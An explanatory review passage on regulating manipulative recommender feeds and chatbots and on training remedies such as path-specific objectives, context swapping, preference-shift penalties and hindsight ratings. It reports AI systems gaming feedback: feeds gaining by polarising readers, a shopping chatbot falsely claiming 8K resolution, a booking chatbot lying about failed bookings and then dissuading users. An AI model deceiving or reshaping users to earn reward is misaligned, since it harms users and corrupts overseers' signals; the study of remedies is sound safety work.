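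Registration and ethics approval don't guarantee good reporting. In *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 adaptive health interventions for people aged 10 to 25. They found at least one methodological concern in every study, though some concerns probably reflected incomplete reporting. Information on ethics was too sparse and inconsistent for them to synthesize. Readers therefore often can't tell from a published trial how well it protected its participants.

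Companies have a stronger reason to withhold evidence of psychological harm, because it could damage their business. Greene and colleagues say platforms are also increasingly unlikely to let outside academics run experiments on them. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The data could reveal a great deal about what people saw, but this access doesn't let researchers run randomized experiments.

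### Bans and lawsuits

Article 5 of the AI Act goes beyond transparency by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the technique's objective or only its effect, so a company can't escape it just by denying that it intended the distortion.

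A chatbot that had learned to talk recovering addicts into a relapse might well meet these conditions. The feed that gives its reader a taste for crime reports probably wouldn't, because its influence is gradual, there may be no single decision to point to, and significant harm would be hard to show. The ban is therefore likely to be more useful against severe cases than against small changes spread over many people.

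Regulators have also used more general rules against designs they consider addictive. The TikTok Lite app had a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. After the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with addictive design more directly.

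Thirty-three US states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young people using them compulsively. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its product contributed to her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her lawsuit to proceed.

Lawsuits like these can compensate people and reveal internal documents, but they begin after the alleged harm. Plaintiffs also have to show that the product caused the harm, and the best evidence would often be a randomized comparison that only the company could have run.

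## Can training remove the incentive to change the user?

A feed benefits from polarizing a reader only if its content changes her interests and those changes lead to more clicks. Carey and colleagues point out that designers can't do much to stop content from affecting people. But designers decide what counts as reward, so they can try to keep that effect from increasing the system's reward.

Krueger and colleagues note that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. If a feed's reward doesn't depend on a reader's opinions, it has no incentive to hide a persuasive article from her, but a feed rewarded for keeping her opinions the same might hide it.

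### Rewarding the clicks the original reader would have made

Carey et al. and Everitt et al. propose rewarding a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then earns the feed no extra reward, because the model still describes the original ones.

Suppose the moderate left-wing reader from the earlier example will see 20 ordinary left-wing articles after whatever the feed shows her next. The table adds an angry left-wing article, with invented figures.

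| Article shown now | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click on each later article | Actual clicks expected | Clicks predicted from her original interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm left-wing | 0.30 | 0.300 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| Right-wing | 0.10 | 0.320 | 6.50 | 6.10 |
| Angry left-wing | 0.35 | 0.305 | 6.45 | 6.35 |

A far-sighted feed that counts actual clicks shows the user the right-wing article, because it makes her more partisan. If the feed counts predicted clicks instead, the angry left-wing article becomes the best choice and the right-wing one the worst.

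The angry article still makes her slightly more partisan. The feed gains nothing from this effect but causes it anyway, because the article she is most likely to click on also happens to change her. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition of a control incentive does not cover such side effects.

The remedy also depends on how engineers build the predictor. They usually fit it to past clicks, and in those records, people who saw a right-wing article went on to click more. A predictor that scored all 21 articles together would learn this pattern and predict 6.50 clicks for the right-wing option, which brings the incentive back. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this objection. If people began to react differently to what they read, a predictor fitted to their clicks would change, and so would the feed's policy. The feed would therefore still be adapting to how its content influences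 people. The influence diagram for the proposal looks the same with either kind of predictor, so the diagram alone can't show that the design is safe.

Carey and colleagues recognized that the predictor must leave out the effect of changed opinions. They suggested a predictor that treats posts as independent, or one trained on users who each saw a single post. Either would give the right-wing article its 6.10, but neither could learn that someone who has just read part one of a series will want part two.

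A model of someone's original opinions also goes out of date. If the operator refreshes it every month, the new model includes any changes the feed has caused by then. A feed trained to maximize reward over a period that extends past the next refresh can therefore increase its reward by changing the person's opinions.

Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables that change together. A feed might have no incentive to alter political opinions but still gain by making readers angry, which may change their opinions.

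### Protecting part of the user's state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalize the idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They split the state into a *delicate* part, Z, and a robust part, S, which the system may use freely. State is delicate if designers would struggle to specify what it should be and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are one of their examples, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them at all.

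In a small version of the diagram, an action A affects the reward R in two ways:

A → S → R

A → Z → R

A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward that reaches R without passing through Z. The system picks the action a that maximizes

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where U is total reward and Z_ā is the value the delicate state would have had under some default action ā. Carey and colleagues use the same kind of imagined mixture to define a control incentive. Here it becomes the training objective.

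Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one.

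If the person ends up in the river anyway, perhaps because the agent made a random move, the agent takes the short path. The equivalent feed would have no incentive to give readers a taste for crime reports, but it would serve that taste once a reader had it. Readers would often want this. However, the feed bases each decision on the reader as she is now, so small accidental changes can accumulate even though it never had an incentive to cause them.

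Designers also have to choose a default for the delicate state. They can simulate how it would develop under a policy they trust, assume a simple rule for its development, or freeze it, which gives the predicted-clicks remedy.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, where population-based training had made readers' interests drift further. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, and left the recommenders' ordinary learning as it was. Across 100 runs, each version reduced the drift without meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Simulating a trusted policy (here, random recommendations) worked marginally better than the other two.

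The drift slowed but didn't stop. Simulated readers on this site always become more interested in whatever they see, so even a random recommender changes them somewhat. An accurate one changes them faster because it shows the same topics more often. The remedy makes people safer only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. A person who gets most of their news from one feed may also face fewer competing influences than the researchers assume.

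Outside a simulator, the objective is hard to estimate. Estimating it requires the later clicks of a reader who saw the right-wing article but has the interests she would have had without it, and no such reader exists. Farquhar and colleagues explain that once effects extend beyond one step, experiments can't identify the objective's value without further assumptions.

The main attraction of a path-specific objective is that it can protect some of a user's traits and not others. A maths tutor's designers could treat a pupil's knowledge of algebra as robust, so that teaching still earns reward, and treat her political views as delicate. But someone has to judge well which traits are delicate. In the news-site test, Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' loyalty as robust, because it seems fine to build loyalty through good service. On a real platform, measured loyalty could also rise through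 compulsive use.

### Moving learners between users

Krueger and colleagues designed *context swapping* to counter incentives that come from the training procedure. For example, population-based training led learners that were supposed to be short-sighted to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Context swapping gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner gives up half a point to cooperate, the one-point benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. Population-based training copies the highest scorers, so a learner that cooperates under context swapping helps a competitor.

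In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar prediction task, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. The exceptions were small populations with frequent copying, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping did not work well on the toy news site.

Farquhar and colleagues later found a likely reason. Swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, so readers' interests drifted less. It then made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation accuracy itself increases drift, so readers eventually changed more. Swapping also only weakens the incentive, because each learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps.

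A company could do something similar by comparing versions of a feed on a fresh sample of people each day, like the samples Google's advertising team used. No version could then win by having changed its users over the previous month. This is one of the easiest remedies to apply because it requires no knowledge of anyone's preferences. But like other ways of shortening a system's horizon, it ignores delayed harm, so clickbait would win more often.

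### Penalizing shifts in preference

The method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tries to predict how a new feed would change people before anyone uses it, and trains the feed to limit the change. It has four steps:

1. **Learn how preferences move.** From records of what people saw and chose, a neural network estimates each person's preferences at the next step. An assumed *choice model* turns these preferences into predicted choices, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what people chose.
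2. **Simulate the new feed.** The network plays the user, responding to each recommendation and updating its preferences, over many imagined futures.
3. **Define safe shifts.** These are changes the designers are willing to trust. The paper uses two: no change from the person's initial preferences, and the "natural" change that would occur under random recommendations.
4. **Penalize the distance from them.**

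Preferences and items are lists of numbers, and an item's engagement value is the product x·u, which is high when item x suits preferences u. The distance between the preferences a policy produces, uₜ, and the safe ones, ūₜ, is

D(u, ū) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·ūₜ].

This measures how much more engaging the chosen items are to the changed person than they would have been to the person with safe preferences. The penalized objective subtracts one distance for each kind of safe shift:

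Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁D(u, u₀) − ν₂D(u, uⁿ),

where u₀ stands for initial preferences, uⁿ for natural ones, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead, which would reward the shift.) Multiplying out, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of three versions of the person:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·xₜ·uₜ + ν₁·xₜ·u₀ + ν₂·xₜ·uⁿₜ.

Suppose a feed has given a reader a taste for crime reports, so that she now values one at 0.8, while her initial and natural selves would value it at 0.2. All three value a cycling story at 0.5. An ordinary feed shows the crime report because it counts only her current values. A penalized feed that gives each self a weight of one third scores the crime report at 0.4 and the cycling story at 0.5, so it has less reason to create the taste. But if it could raise her value for crime reports above 1.1,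 creating the taste could still increase its score. The changed reader's values stop counting only when the weights on her initial and natural selves add up to 1, and the objective then resembles the predicted-clicks remedy.

The simulation represents each person's preferences as a direction on a circle. People's preferences start near 130 degrees, and their choices are most predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a feed can get more engagement by moving their preferences to one of those two directions. People mostly drift towards one of them under random recommendations, but the unpenalized feed trained by reinforcement learning drives them to the other.

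| Total engagement value, judged by | Short-sighted feed | Far-sighted feed | Far-sighted feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users as they became | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users' natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalized feed does far better on the last two measures, but it was trained on them. The more informative result is that people's preferences visibly stayed closer to what they would otherwise have become. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized far-sighted feed. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company would probably disagree, since Pinterest has adopted changes for gains of less than half a percent.

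Those figures come from feeds trained directly on the simulated users. When the feeds trained on the learned model instead, as a real company might prefer for safety, the penalty still worked and reduced engagement by 14%. The model was less reliable for evaluating feeds. It estimated that the unpenalized feed's choices would score 1.48 by users' natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.83. It correctly ranked the penalized feed higher, but an operator who looked only at the unpenalized feed's estimate would have missed the problem.

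Real users would be harder to model. Half of the simulated records came from a feed that chose at random 80% of the time, which makes it easy to predict how users respond to random recommendations. A platform's records come mostly from feeds built to hold attention. The model of how users choose may also be wrong, and many users have already changed under earlier feeds. The paper proposes estimating what users were like at the start from their later choices, but these estimates get less reliable the longer people have used the product.

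The "natural" baseline is also flawed because it depends on what the catalogue contains. If crime reports are cheap to produce and make up most of a feed's catalogue, random recommendations will be mostly crime reports, and a reader who acquires a taste for them will appear to have changed naturally. The penalty can also discourage welcome changes, such as a music listener's discovery of jazz, if random recommendations would not have produced them. The paper treats this as an acceptable result of caution.

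### Ratings given with hindsight

Designers can change when people give their approval, instead of changing how a system values the user's state. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers who know little about three products and have to ask about their features. In ordinary training, shoppers rate the chatbot at the end of the chat, so it can get a good rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

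In their method, the shopper first decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as the shopper discovering that the television lacks 8K, and an evaluator rates the chatbot only afterward. The simulated outcome can be kept independent of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Simulated evaluators supplied the training ratings, but 200 real people tested the results, using pre-written answers from each chatbot.

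| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

This is the best evidence from real people for any of these remedies. It also shows that a company can learn little from ratings at the end of a chat, which were almost the same for the two chatbots. Training with hindsight reduced sycophancy in general only slightly. On a standard test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

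People who bought nothing in the human test got no further information before their second rating. Hindsight helps only if it includes what people missed, because a system can learn to discourage them from acting. After a filter stopped Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, for example, it learned to talk users out of booking.

Liang and colleagues also assume that the shopper's preferences stay fixed. A shopper who wanted 8K still wants it after the purchase, so her later rating is a good guide to whether she got it. Rating in hindsight corrects mistaken expectations but not changed values, since the converted conspiracy theorist would approve however late the rating came.

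A feed could apply the same idea by asking people weeks later whether they are glad they watched what they did. The ADAPT exercise trial's design already uses a weekly survey as its algorithm's reward. One practical difficulty for a feed is that someone who sees 400 videos a day has seen about 12,000 by the end of a month, and a single answer about all of them gives very little information about which ones to recommend.

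### What chatbot developers have tried

Adding safety examples and filtering out harmful conversations did not reliably stop Williams and colleagues' chatbots from gaming feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most proposals for training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or need cumbersome evaluations. Training a model to say only true things requires developers to define truth, and can reward deception that is harder to detect. Training it to support users' wellbeing or autonomy is difficult because what people want in the moment can differ from what they say they want after reflection.

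Another approach is to give user approval less influence on training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot used by the public. Its developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but they concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward.

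They found several reasons for this. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups scores long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to approve at the end of a conversation, which is why Meta's chatbot, trained to earn heart reactions, learned to say goodbye too much. Some activities, such as romantic role-play, get a different mix of approval and disapproval than others do, so the model can predict ratings by identifying the activity instead of evaluating the reply.

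After an experiment with one version failed, the social chatbot's developers used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, and the scores help choose which ones it learns from. This limits how far the model can exploit errors in the predictions, because training selects only from replies the model already produces. But repeated selection can still change a model a lot, as it did with Williams and colleagues' chatbots. The developers also still want the chatbot to be engaging, so this approach protects their measure of quality more than it protects users from being changed.

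### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Causal link it cuts | What designers must know about users | What it sacrifices | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks predicted from original interests | From changed interests to reward | Original interests, and responses to single items | New interests and links between items | Simulated readers |
| Path-specific objective | From the protected state to reward | Which state to protect, and how it would develop by default | Reward for welcome changes in that state | Simulated readers |
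| Context swapping | From a learner's past actions to its own later score | Nothing | Attention to delayed benefit and harm | Simulated readers |
| Preference-shift penalty | None, but shifts cost reward | How preferences move and how they lead to choices | Engagement, and welcome changes that aren't on the safe list | Simulated users |
| Hindsight ratings | From false expectations to approval | The likely outcome of each choice | Quick feedback | 200 people, after training on simulated ratings |
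| Approval for ranking only | None, but approval has less effect on training | Nothing beyond their reactions | Some of what approval reveals about quality | Users of a deployed chatbot |

The choice of training method depends on how the system can affect people. For a shopping assistant that might mislead customers about a product, hindsight ratings address the problem directly. For a feed that might change what people want, a path-specific objective or a preference-shift penalty fits better, but both rely on estimates of preferences that nobody can check directly. Context swapping is worth adding wherever a company repeatedly selects among versions of a system, provided the company measures delayed harm separately.

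The feed remedies now need tests on real people. The trial outlined earlier could include another group whose long-horizon feed trains with a penalty. If the penalty works, that group's final tastes should be closer to those of people whose feed doesn't learn. The trial would also measure how much the penalty reduces engagement, which a simulation can't establish.

Before retraining anything, a platform could fit a preference model to its existing records and estimate how much its current feed changes users' preferences. It could check the model against clicks on a few randomly chosen items, as in the trial. If the model predicts those clicks poorly after three months of ordinary use, the platform shouldn't rely on it for a training penalty.
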